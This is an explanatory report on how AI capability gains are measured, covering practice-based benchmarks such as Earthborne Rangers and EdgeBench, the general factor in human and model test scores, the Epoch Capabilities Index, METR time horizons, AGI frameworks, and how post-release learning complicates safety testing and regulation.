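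The choice of decks in *Earthborne Rangers* shows why this could matter for language models. Suppose a model's usual deck earns 10 objectives, and an unfamiliar one has a one in four chance of earning 16 and otherwise earns 6. The new deck earns 8.5 on average, so a model trained on single games should stick with the old one. Over ten games with memory, it would do better to try the new deck once and keep whichever is better. It would then average 8.5 objectives in the first game and 11.5 in each of the other nine, for a total of 112 instead of 100.

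The models that kept choosing the same deck in July behaved the way training on single attempts would teach them to, though that doesn't prove their training was the cause. Epoch AI thought focused training could probably improve play at this and similar games, and that AI companies simply hadn't made it a priority. It is not publicly known whether companies changed their training before the autumn models.

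A harness can encourage exploration without further training. Single agents kept repeating the same strategies, so since September Epoch AI has also tested models in a setup where a lead agent can direct up to four others, each playing its own game. The lead agent can assign them different decks and compare the results. An improvement achieved this way reflects the whole system, and the same model playing alone might not show it.

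Training over a series of attempts would have the same limits seen in the slot-machine networks and the Adaptive Agent. A model that practised learning board games might learn to take excellent notes about them and still be poor at learning from a client's complaints.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

Epoch AI reported on 1 July 2026 that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed no improvement with practice. Six days later, *EdgeBench* reported that agents improve along a precise and predictable curve. Its five models included both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so differences between models can't explain the contrasting results.

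One likely explanation is that the agent keeps different things between attempts. In *EdgeBench*, it works on the same program or proof for 12 hours, and each improvement stays in the file even if the agent forgets the reason for it. In *Earthborne Rangers*, the board resets after each game, so the agent keeps only what it has learned. It has to carry this over through summaries and notes, which the July models handled badly.

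The tasks also differ in their feedback. ByteDance Seed chose tasks for their frequent and informative feedback, such as failed tests and error messages. A player of *Earthborne Rangers* has to discover what the objectives are, and may not find out for hours that she chose the wrong deck. Results within Continual Learning Bench also suggest that feedback matters. Claude Code's normalised gain was 65 per cent on the sales forecasts, where it received a score each year, but it gained nothing on the disease studies, which gave no scores. The disease studies were also harder in other ways, so feedback may not fully explain the difference.

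The benchmarks also measure improvement differently. *EdgeBench* records the best result so far, so setbacks don't lower the score. Continual Learning Bench averages over all the tasks, including those where memory made performance worse. EBR-bench uses the better of two late games, an approach somewhere between the other two.

Researchers could test the first explanation by interrupting *EdgeBench* runs every few hours, deleting the agent's work and leaving only its notes. An agent that had learned how to do the task would quickly rebuild what it had lost. If rebuilding took nearly as long as the original work, most of the agent's earlier progress was in the deleted files.

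## How to tell a general gain from many specific ones

Each benchmark of repeated practice measures improvement at one kind of task. But scores on many different tests sometimes rise together, as they do when children stay in school longer or when AI companies release new models. A rise like this could mean that a general ability improved, or that the learners got better at each test separately.

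### What an extra year of school adds

People with more schooling do better on intelligence tests, but part of the reason is that children who score well tend to stay in school. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, pooled 142 results from more than 600,000 people, using only studies with some way around this problem. There were three designs:

- Some studies compared people who had similar test scores when young but then spent different lengths of time in education. An extra year was worth 1.2 IQ points.
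- Others used changes in the law. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and some districts did so earlier than others, more or less at random. Researchers compared the test scores of young men from these districts when they entered military service, and put the benefit at 3.7 points a year. The average for studies of this kind was 2.1 points.
- The rest used the cut-off date for starting school. Children born just before and just after it are almost the same age, but one group has had an extra year of lessons. Here the average was 5.2 points.

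Each design has a weakness. A childhood test measures ability imperfectly, so two children with the same score may differ in ability, and the abler one is more likely to go to university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* reports that the apparent benefit of higher education shrinks after allowing for this measurement error. Changes in the law mostly affect pupils who would otherwise have left early, so they reveal little about longer courses. The cut-off studies tested children of about ten, and none followed them into adulthood. Many of their tests covered school subjects, where the gain was 6.2 points, compared with 3.8 on other tests.

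Still, all three study designs showed a benefit, and in the studies of changes in the law it remained at about age 70. Schooling very probably raises test scores. However, most of the studies analysed separate tests, so Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not determine whether g had risen.

### Did schooling raise g or separate skills?

Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, tried to tell a general gain from specific ones with data on 1,091 people born in 1936, most from around Edinburgh. Most had taken an intelligence test at 11, and at about 70 they took ten varied tests.

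The researchers compared three statistical models, which are easiest to picture as diagrams of arrows. In every diagram, arrows run from intelligence at 11 to years of education and to g at 70, and from g to each of the ten tests. Only the arrows from education differ:

- g only: education → g → all ten tests
- g and skills: education → g → all ten tests, and education → some tests directly
- skills only: education → some tests directly, with no arrow to g

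Under the g-only model, a rise in g should lift each test score in proportion to the test's loading. If schooling raised g by 0.2 standard deviations, scores would rise by 0.16 on a test with a loading of 0.8 and by 0.08 on a test with a loading of 0.4. The skills-only model allows any pattern of gains, which makes it easier to fit to the data. Ritchie and colleagues therefore used AIC, a measure that penalises a model for each extra arrow and gives better models a lower score.

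| Model | AIC |
|---|---|
| g only | 53,515.4 |
| g and two skills | 53,506.2 |
| Seven skills only | 53,496.3 |

The skills-only model fitted best, and the differences in fit are unlikely to be due to chance. Schooling had the largest effect on remembering stories. It also helped with word pairs, pattern puzzles and quick matching of symbols, among other tests. It did not improve scores on three tests: repeating numbers backwards, putting mixed letters and numbers in order, and copying a sequence of positions. All three involve holding information in mind for a few seconds. Scores on these tests should also have risen if schooling had raised g.

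The conclusion depends heavily on those three tests. The results would look the same if schooling had raised g but something else had lowered scores on those tests. Most participants took the last tests about half a century after leaving school, and a general benefit might have faded by then. Because the participants took only one test at 11, the researchers could not measure how much each person's g had changed.

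The specific gains were also fairly broad, since seven of the ten tests benefited. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that schooling might improve reasoning by teaching better strategies, or by making heavy demands on memory and reasoning for years. The Scottish results fit the first explanation better, because the tests of short-term memory showed no benefit.

### Rising IQ scores and practice at the tests

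Average IQ scores rose by roughly three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn. A century at that rate would add 30 points, so an average person from 1900 would score about 70 by today's standards. Few people believe that half the population of 1900 had an intellectual disability by today's definition, which suggests that the tests partly measure something narrower than general intelligence.

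Ritchie and colleagues cite a 2013 meta-analysis by Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier, who concluded that the abilities that rose most tended to have lower g loadings. Te Nijenhuis and other colleagues had found in 2007 that when people retook tests, most of the improvement was also on the less g-loaded ones. Coaching seems to work similarly. Someone who has learned the tricks of a particular puzzle will score higher on it without getting better at unrelated problems.

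These studies usually calculate the correlation between the tests' g loadings and their gains. A negative correlation is weaker evidence against a rise in g than it seems. In this invented example, g rises by half a standard deviation, or 7.5 IQ points, and people also improve at each test separately.

| Test | Loading on g | Gain from g | Separate gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
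| B | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.59 |

Gains on a set of tests can have a correlation of −1 with the tests' g loadings even when g rose a lot, if specific skills improved enough more on the tests with low loadings. A negative correlation therefore shows only that a rise in g can't be the whole explanation. A typical set of about ten tests is also too small for a reliable correlation, and a test's loading depends on which other tests are in the set. The Flynn effect, moreover, has been large on abstract pattern puzzles, which have high loadings.

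### g as a summary of overlapping skills

This report has so far treated g as a quantity that can rise or fall. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes the statistical pattern, which is well established, from the theory that a single ability causes it. Several psychologists accept the pattern but reject the theory.

Godfrey Thomson proposed the oldest alternative to a general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 unrelated skills, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25 skills, which gives a correlation of about 25 ÷ 50, or 0.5. That is close to the average correlation between real mental tests, even though this imaginary mind has no general ability. Later theories add that developing one skill can make it easier to develop others, so skills become correlated as a child grows.

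Supporters of a single cause point out that independently designed sets of tests yield versions of g that correlate at more than 0.95, and that g predicts performance at school and at work. But Thomson's account could explain both facts, since any large set of tests would draw on most of the same skills, and so would most jobs.

If Thomson was right, a general gain and many specific ones are partly the same thing. A course that improved 10 of the 100 skills would improve about five of the skills behind each test, so every score would rise a little. One could describe this as a small rise in g or as ten specific gains, but it would be more useful to know which skills improved and how many tasks depend on them.

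### Finding a general factor in language models

Researchers now apply the same statistics to language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a mental test. Here is an invented example with four models.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Reading | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| X | 40 | 60 | 40 | 49 |
| Y | 60 | 40 | 80 | 74 |
| Z | 80 | 80 | 60 | 100 |

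The correlation is 0.8 between maths and coding, 0.8 between maths and reading, and 0.4 between coding and reading. The next step is to put the three columns on the same standard scale and find the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models. The best weights are 0.64 for maths and 0.54 each for coding and reading. This sum captures 78 per cent of the variation, whereas with three unrelated benchmarks and many models it would capture about a third. The last column shows the sum, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. This method is called principal component analysis, and psychologists often use a similar one, factor analysis.

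Burnell, Hao and colleagues were among the first to try this, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). Ilić and Gignac followed with a larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Krakauer used newer models.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation explained |
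|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by one factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by one factor |

In people, g typically explains 40 to 50 per cent of the variance in test scores. Part of the difference between people and AI models comes from the tests. AI benchmarks often have hundreds of questions, and a model doesn't get tired or have a bad day, so chance affects its scores less. The benchmarks are also more alike than the parts of a good IQ test. None of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests involved spatial ability, for example, and many measured knowledge of school and university subjects. Ilić and Gignac therefore left open whether their factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has already learned.

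Burnell and colleagues found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and predicting text. Their sample was small and the statistical fit was poor, though a second method produced much the same three groups. They also looked at how each ability related to a model's size and to instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions.

| Ability | Correlation with size | Correlation with instruction tuning |
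|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Reasoning | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Predicting text | 0.49 | −0.50 |

Larger models tended to be better at reasoning, comprehension and predicting text. Instruction-tuned models were better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, and their small advantage in comprehension could be due to chance. A single general score would have hidden this trade-off.

### Size, data and release date

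A general factor appears whenever some models are better than others at most things, whatever the reason. Newer models usually have more weights than older ones and are trained with more data and computing power. Scores on almost any two benchmarks will therefore be highly correlated across a set of models released between 2019 and 2025.

Krakauer tested how much of the pattern comes from release dates. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model scored above or below it. The general factor's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so dates explain some of the pattern but not most of it. However, two models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and budget.

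Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general score and its number of weights. Most of the improvement came below about 10 billion weights. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is often a proxy for size. When he added size to his statistical model of a public leaderboard, the dominant factor disappeared and the fit improved.

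The general factor may still be real, because making a model larger may improve many abilities at once. Ilić and Gignac mention an experiment in which Google trained its PaLM 2 model at four sizes and tested each version on 27 benchmarks. Performance generally improved with size, though not equally on every test. An experiment that changes mainly one thing is much better evidence of a broad benefit than a correlation across hundreds of models from different companies. But it only shows that scores rose, and a larger model may simply store more of the material covered by the benchmarks.

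Krakauer also reports that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, it explained 92 per cent of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. He takes this as a sign that models are becoming more specialised. But the later figure rests on only four models, and the share stayed above 90 per cent when he analysed all the models together. Scores on different benchmarks also tend to correlate less among models of similar quality, just as height predicts basketball skill less well among professional players than among the general public.

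### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known general score for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks. Most models have taken only some of them, and old benchmarks become too easy to separate new models, so a simple average would be misleading. Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows a solution from educational testing, where students often sit different exams:

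expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The software estimates all three quantities together from the table of scores. Models tested on both easy and hard benchmarks allow it to place the rest on the same scale. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

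Two benchmarks with the same difficulty can have very different slopes:

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (%) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39 | 25 |
| 145 | 49 | 48 |
| 150 | 59 | 72 |

ARC-AGI distinguishes well between models whose ability is close to its difficulty, but much weaker models all score near zero and much stronger ones near 100 per cent. Scores on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, rise more gradually with ability, so it distinguishes between models over a wider range.

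Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without extended reasoning. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the scale's spacing depends on statistical assumptions, as it does with IQ. A rise from 140 to 150 need not be the same improvement as one from 150 to 160, so a straight line on the chart doesn't show that ability is growing at a steady rate.

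The formula also represents each model's capability as a single number, so the index can't by itself show that a single capability exists. Two models with opposite strengths could get the same score. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being excellent in its own field.

A high ECI also doesn't guarantee fast learning. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 have almost identical ECIs of 161.1 and 161.6, but Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both have an ECI of about 158, but neither improved at *Earthborne Rangers*.

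### Why correlation doesn't show what one change would do

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one component captured about half the variation in scores, and it describes two worlds that would produce this result. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on very different tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each one separately because customers want all of them.

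Suppose a company buys new training data for maths, coding and reading every year. Each set of data adds 20 points to its own benchmark and nothing to the others. The company's models from the first four years score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on all three benchmarks. The correlation between any two benchmarks is 1, and a single factor explains all the variation, although no improvement carried over from one subject to another. If the company bought only maths data in the fifth year, only the maths score would rise.

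Cities with more restaurants also have more dentists, because both depend on population. It would be the same mistake to conclude that opening a restaurant brings a dentist to town.

Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world in the second-largest component. Models that scored high on it were good at using software and completing office tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced maths. The top five were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding and agents, and this work apparently didn't make its models equally outstanding at maths. But the component was only borderline statistically significant, and Epoch AI doesn't treat it as strong evidence.

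AI companies also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if every improvement spread widely. But they might do so even then, if specialised training also improves other abilities.

Better evidence would come from something like Norway's school reform. A company could train two copies of the same model, give one of them extra practice at coding, and compare the two on a wide range of unrelated tests. Epoch AI suggests the easier check of finding an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and seeing whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what companies train their models on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model.

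## How gains in AI capability should be described

Announcements of new AI models mostly report higher scores. A model can score higher because it knows more at the start, learns faster, uses more computing power or has a better harness, and readers often can't tell which. Developers and evaluators now describe gains in several ways, each of which leaves out something different.

### Scores, indexes and task lengths

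The simplest description of a gain in AI capability is a higher score on one benchmark. A composite index such as the ECI covers more tasks but still summarises a model's capability in one number. Both mostly measure starting performance, because the model usually attempts each task without having practised it.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, expresses capability in a more familiar unit. It rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it, and then fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer:

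success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^s)

A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and s controls how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months for six years.

A horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean that a model works for 12 hours or that it is reliable. Suppose two models have this horizon, but s is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The first succeeds 80 per cent of the time on three-hour tasks, while the second reaches that rate only on 45-minute tasks.

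The estimates have also become less precise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them, and because the model could already do most of the tasks in the set.

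*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the time-horizon measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on tasks with checkable results is therefore weak evidence of good judgement.

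*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark time horizons with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. However, Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from ECI scores, and real requests are often vague or impossible. The gap shows that the two kinds of task differ greatly, so any reported horizon needs a description of the tasks used to measure it.

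### DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from Google DeepMind that divides human thinking into ten faculties. It proposes a profile of abilities with no overall score. Shane Legg, who helped devise the single formula for universal intelligence in 2007, is a co-author.

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in sights, sounds and text |
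| Generation | Producing speech, text and actions |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters |
| Learning | Acquiring new knowledge and skills |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting impulses and switching between ideas |
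| Problem solving | Finding solutions in a particular field |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social situations and responding well |

The last two combine several of the others. Burnell and colleagues also want evaluators to report speed, which they leave off the list because it depends partly on hardware.

To test a system, evaluators first give it a wide range of tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks secret so that the system can't have trained on them, and an outside organisation checks the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should reflect the population but include only people who finished secondary school. Finally, the evaluators calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms in each faculty. A system might beat 95 per cent of them at reasoning and 30 per cent at learning,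 and the profile would show both figures with their margins of error.

Burnell and colleagues expect a system above the human median in all ten faculties to do well in many real situations. Most people wouldn't meet this standard. If scores follow a bell curve and any two faculties correlate at 0.5, only one person in eleven is above the median in all ten.

The framework also separates learning from memory, so a system that takes in a new fact but later loses it has failed at memory, not learning. Learning includes forming concepts, watching others, responding to rewards, practising skills and picking up languages. Many current systems learn only during training or from their input, but Burnell and colleagues think that robust behaviour requires a system to retain what it learns over time.

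A profile can therefore show that a system knows a lot but learns poorly. However, a percentile for learning is hard to interpret unless we know how much practice came before it. If evaluators used final scores, Nora would rank above Paul after one session and below him after five. Evaluators would need to report both the gain and the amount of practice that produced it.

The framework is not a finished test, and its published profiles describe hypothetical systems. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) named learning and metacognition among the five faculties where existing tests have the largest gaps, and announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests.

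Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system, including its tools, because that is what people use and companies often don't disclose how the parts work. They acknowledge that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when she picks up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the result shows how well it searches rather than what it remembers.

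### One score from ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also divides intelligence into ten abilities, but it adds up the scores, with each ability worth up to 10 points. It defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results.

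| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score rose by 30 points, and a third of that gain came from seeing and hearing. Reasoning also improved, and the reasoning tests include working out an unstated rule from feedback, which is a kind of learning within a task. GPT-5 was better at a wide range of tasks, but both models scored zero on storing new information for the long term.

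Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts whether a system that can't retain anything between sessions deserves to be called generally intelligent. Such a system could still score 90 out of 100 if ten abilities are weighted equally. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the total is an arithmetic mean, so strong abilities can make up for missing ones. Multiplying the ten scores would prevent this, but it would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero and hide the progress between them. If all ten scores are reported, readers don't have to choose between these methods.

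The advantages of Hendrycks and colleagues' approach are that people have already applied it to real models and that its single total is easy to follow over time. DeepMind's approach compares models with people more clearly, because it uses a measured sample of people instead of an ideal adult. Both measure breadth mainly by how many kinds of ability they include. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that covering many domains is different from coping with new conditions, and a model could do well in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains while depending on familiar kinds of question. DeepMind's secret and varied tasks reduce this problem, but they don't show how far a particular improvement extends to other tasks.

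### A form for reporting gains

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, distinguishes between a system doing better on a task because someone gave it a hint, because it used more computing, and because it kept something useful from earlier work. Sunehag counts only the last as learning. To demonstrate learning, researchers have to compare two versions of the system that differ only in what they kept.

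Researchers also have to decide what belongs to the system. If a harness writes a helpful prompt for a model, the prompt is the system's own work when the harness is part of the system, but outside help when researchers are testing the model alone.

A report of a gain could use seven headings.

| Heading | What to report |
|---|---|
| Starting performance | The score before any practice on the task |
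| Gain from practice | The score after practice, minus the score of an identical copy without it |
| Ceiling | The level at which practice stopped helping, or the longest practice tried |
| Breadth | The unrelated tasks tested, with a result for each |
| Persistence | What the system can still do after a reset, with and without its notes |
| Experience and cost | Attempts, actions or hours of practice, any known training on similar tasks, and money spent |
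| Harness | Tools, memory, number of agents and human help |

Measuring how much an agent gained from practice requires comparing it with a copy that has no memory of that practice, because later tasks may be easier than earlier ones. Suppose a bookkeeping agent gets 40 per cent of its first cases right and 65 per cent after a month. If a copy with no memory of the month gets 45 per cent on the same late cases, practice added 20 of the 25 points, and the other 5 came from easier cases.

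Very few evaluations could provide a result for every line. EBR-bench measures gain from practice at one game, and ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes but not its earlier training. Where evaluators have no result, they should write "not measured", so that readers don't assume a good one.

### Two announcements rewritten

In November 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. It called the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR based this mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, which involves training a small language model quickly, and on information that Anthropic provided in a questionnaire and an interview. A narrower version would be:

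In September 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 performed strongly on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. Based on this result and information from Anthropic, METR judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results. This judgement does not cover how much the model improves with practice, how persistent it is, or how wide a range of unrelated tasks it can do.

METR explained its reasons directly below the claim, so the claim is not misleading in context. But it becomes much broader when people repeat it without the explanation.

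The second example is OpenAI's announcement that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The evidence included how often agents succeeded at tasks from OpenAI's staff, as judged by another AI system. A rewritten claim might say:

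From January to July 2026, OpenAI's coding agents generally succeeded at a growing share of the research tasks staff gave them, counting only tasks with a clear outcome. Over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. Gain from practice, ceiling and persistence were not reported.

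Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes could raise or lower the success rate, depending on how those tasks went. New models, better harnesses and researchers learning what to delegate could all have contributed to its rise over time.

The word "intern" also suggests learning on the job, which OpenAI didn't claim. Employers expect a human intern to know much more about the work by the end of the summer. OpenAI's definition covers only what the system can do, so an agent could meet it without retaining anything it learned from earlier tasks.

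### Learning after a safety test

Companies test new models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, before releasing them. Epoch AI points out that these tests are less conclusive if a system can learn unfamiliar tasks after release, because it could gain a dangerous ability that way.

Nora and Paul show how this could happen. Suppose a score of 75 on some task would be dangerous. On the first day Nora scores 60 and Paul 20, so both would look safe on a test without practice, and Paul would look much safer than Nora. But Paul passes 75 in his fifth session and Nora in her fourteenth. An evaluator needs to know how quickly each improves and where each levels off.

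AI agents raise a further difficulty because one agent's notes can be passed to thousands of copies of it. A rare discovery by one agent could then give all the copies a new ability.

Evaluators could let a system practise before they score it, and repeat the tests after release with the memory and tools that customers use. Developers could also clear an agent's memory regularly, although customers would lose some of the benefit of its experience. Practice makes a test slower and more expensive, and if the skill is dangerous, the evaluators would be helping the system acquire it. They would need to run the test in secure surroundings and delete the system's notes afterwards. Results also go out of date quickly. The successors of the models that failed to improve at *Earthborne Rangers* in July 2026 did improve by the autumn.

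Safety rules only partly address this. In August 2026, early evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, a category in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI then moved work with Astra to more secure research environments. So a framework can prompt action on early evidence, before a final test. But these restrictions applied to a particular model, and an agent can gain abilities through its notes while the model stays the same.

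The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has rules for systems that keep learning. A high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must pass an assessment before it goes on the market and another after any substantial modification. Changes from continued learning don't count as a substantial modification if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. This exemption works for changes a provider can foresee, but the most worrying abilities may be ones nobody expected. The Act's duties for high-risk systems had not taken effect by the end of 2026.

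Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model usually takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. An agent that learns by writing notes uses no training computing, so it would never reach this threshold, however much it learned. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful models are also expected to keep assessing serious risks throughout a model's life, and these assessments could cover what agents learn in use.

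### Building a better successor

An AI system can also contribute to progress by helping researchers build the next one, which is different from learning. An agent could write excellent training code for its successor and remember nothing about it the next day. In meta-learning terms, it would be working on the outer loop. An agent with a good inner loop could master new games quickly and still be no help with AI research.

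OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), a follow-up to the September report, gave new figures on the company's agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 (%) | October 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 | 46 |
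| 4 to 8 hours | 13 | 35 |

The success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These are large improvements, but they don't show that any agent learned from its work between March and October. OpenAI's models changed during that time, so the figures mostly compare the starting performance of different systems. The tasks may also have become harder, since researchers tend to delegate more difficult work as agents improve. If so, the real improvement was larger than the measured one.

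The figures also don't show how much faster OpenAI builds better models. In September it reported that its agents worked 3.1 days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this doesn't mean 3.1 times as much science. Researchers ran more experiments than before, but they also had more computing power.

Work that agents can't do limits the overall gain. Suppose agents make 40 per cent of a research project five times faster and leave the rest unchanged. A project that took 100 days now takes 68, so it is about 1.5 times as fast. Even if the agents did their part instantly, the project would still take 60 days.

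An experiment can measure this kind of help more directly. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with only one task, and it didn't measure the speed-up over working without AI. Still, random assignment makes it much better evidence of what a newer model adds than a count of agents' working hours. Newsroom America mentions a METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, but the public version is heavily redacted.

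Sunehag sets a stricter standard for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep improving their own successors. Each new system must be more efficient at improving AI than the one that helped to build it, either needing less work for a similar advance or achieving a bigger advance with the same resources. For example, the systems would meet the standard so far if one improvement took 100 units of work, the next comparable one took 80 and the one after that took 64. If the third took 110 instead, the process would have stalled.

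Machine work has to count as well as human work. If a project that once took 100 days of human work now takes 50, plus 500 days of agents' work, it may finish sooner even though it takes more work in total. So progress can get faster without meeting Sunehag's standard. OpenAI's success rates are compatible with recursive self-improvement but can't establish it, because they don't compare the work required for successive improvements.

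### When only the result matters

One could object that this detail matters only to researchers. A hospital that buys an AI system wants it to read scans correctly, and a regulator wants to know whether it harms anyone. Neither has much reason to care whether a good result comes from stored knowledge, fast learning or a well-designed harness.

Accuracy and price may be enough to describe a system that does a fixed task under fixed conditions, as when the hospital tests the same system it will use, on similar scans, and the system doesn't change. But general scores are a poor substitute for such a test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two models with the highest ECI scores.

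Regulators and long-term buyers have to consider a system's future results, which depend on what it can learn. Suppose a company is choosing between two agents for a year. The first does 70 per cent of the work correctly and never improves. The second starts at 55 per cent and gains one point a week until it reaches 85. The first is better on the day of purchase, but the second averages about 76 per cent over the year. If the supplier clears the second agent's memory every four weeks, however, that agent never gets past 59 per cent, and the company should buy the first.
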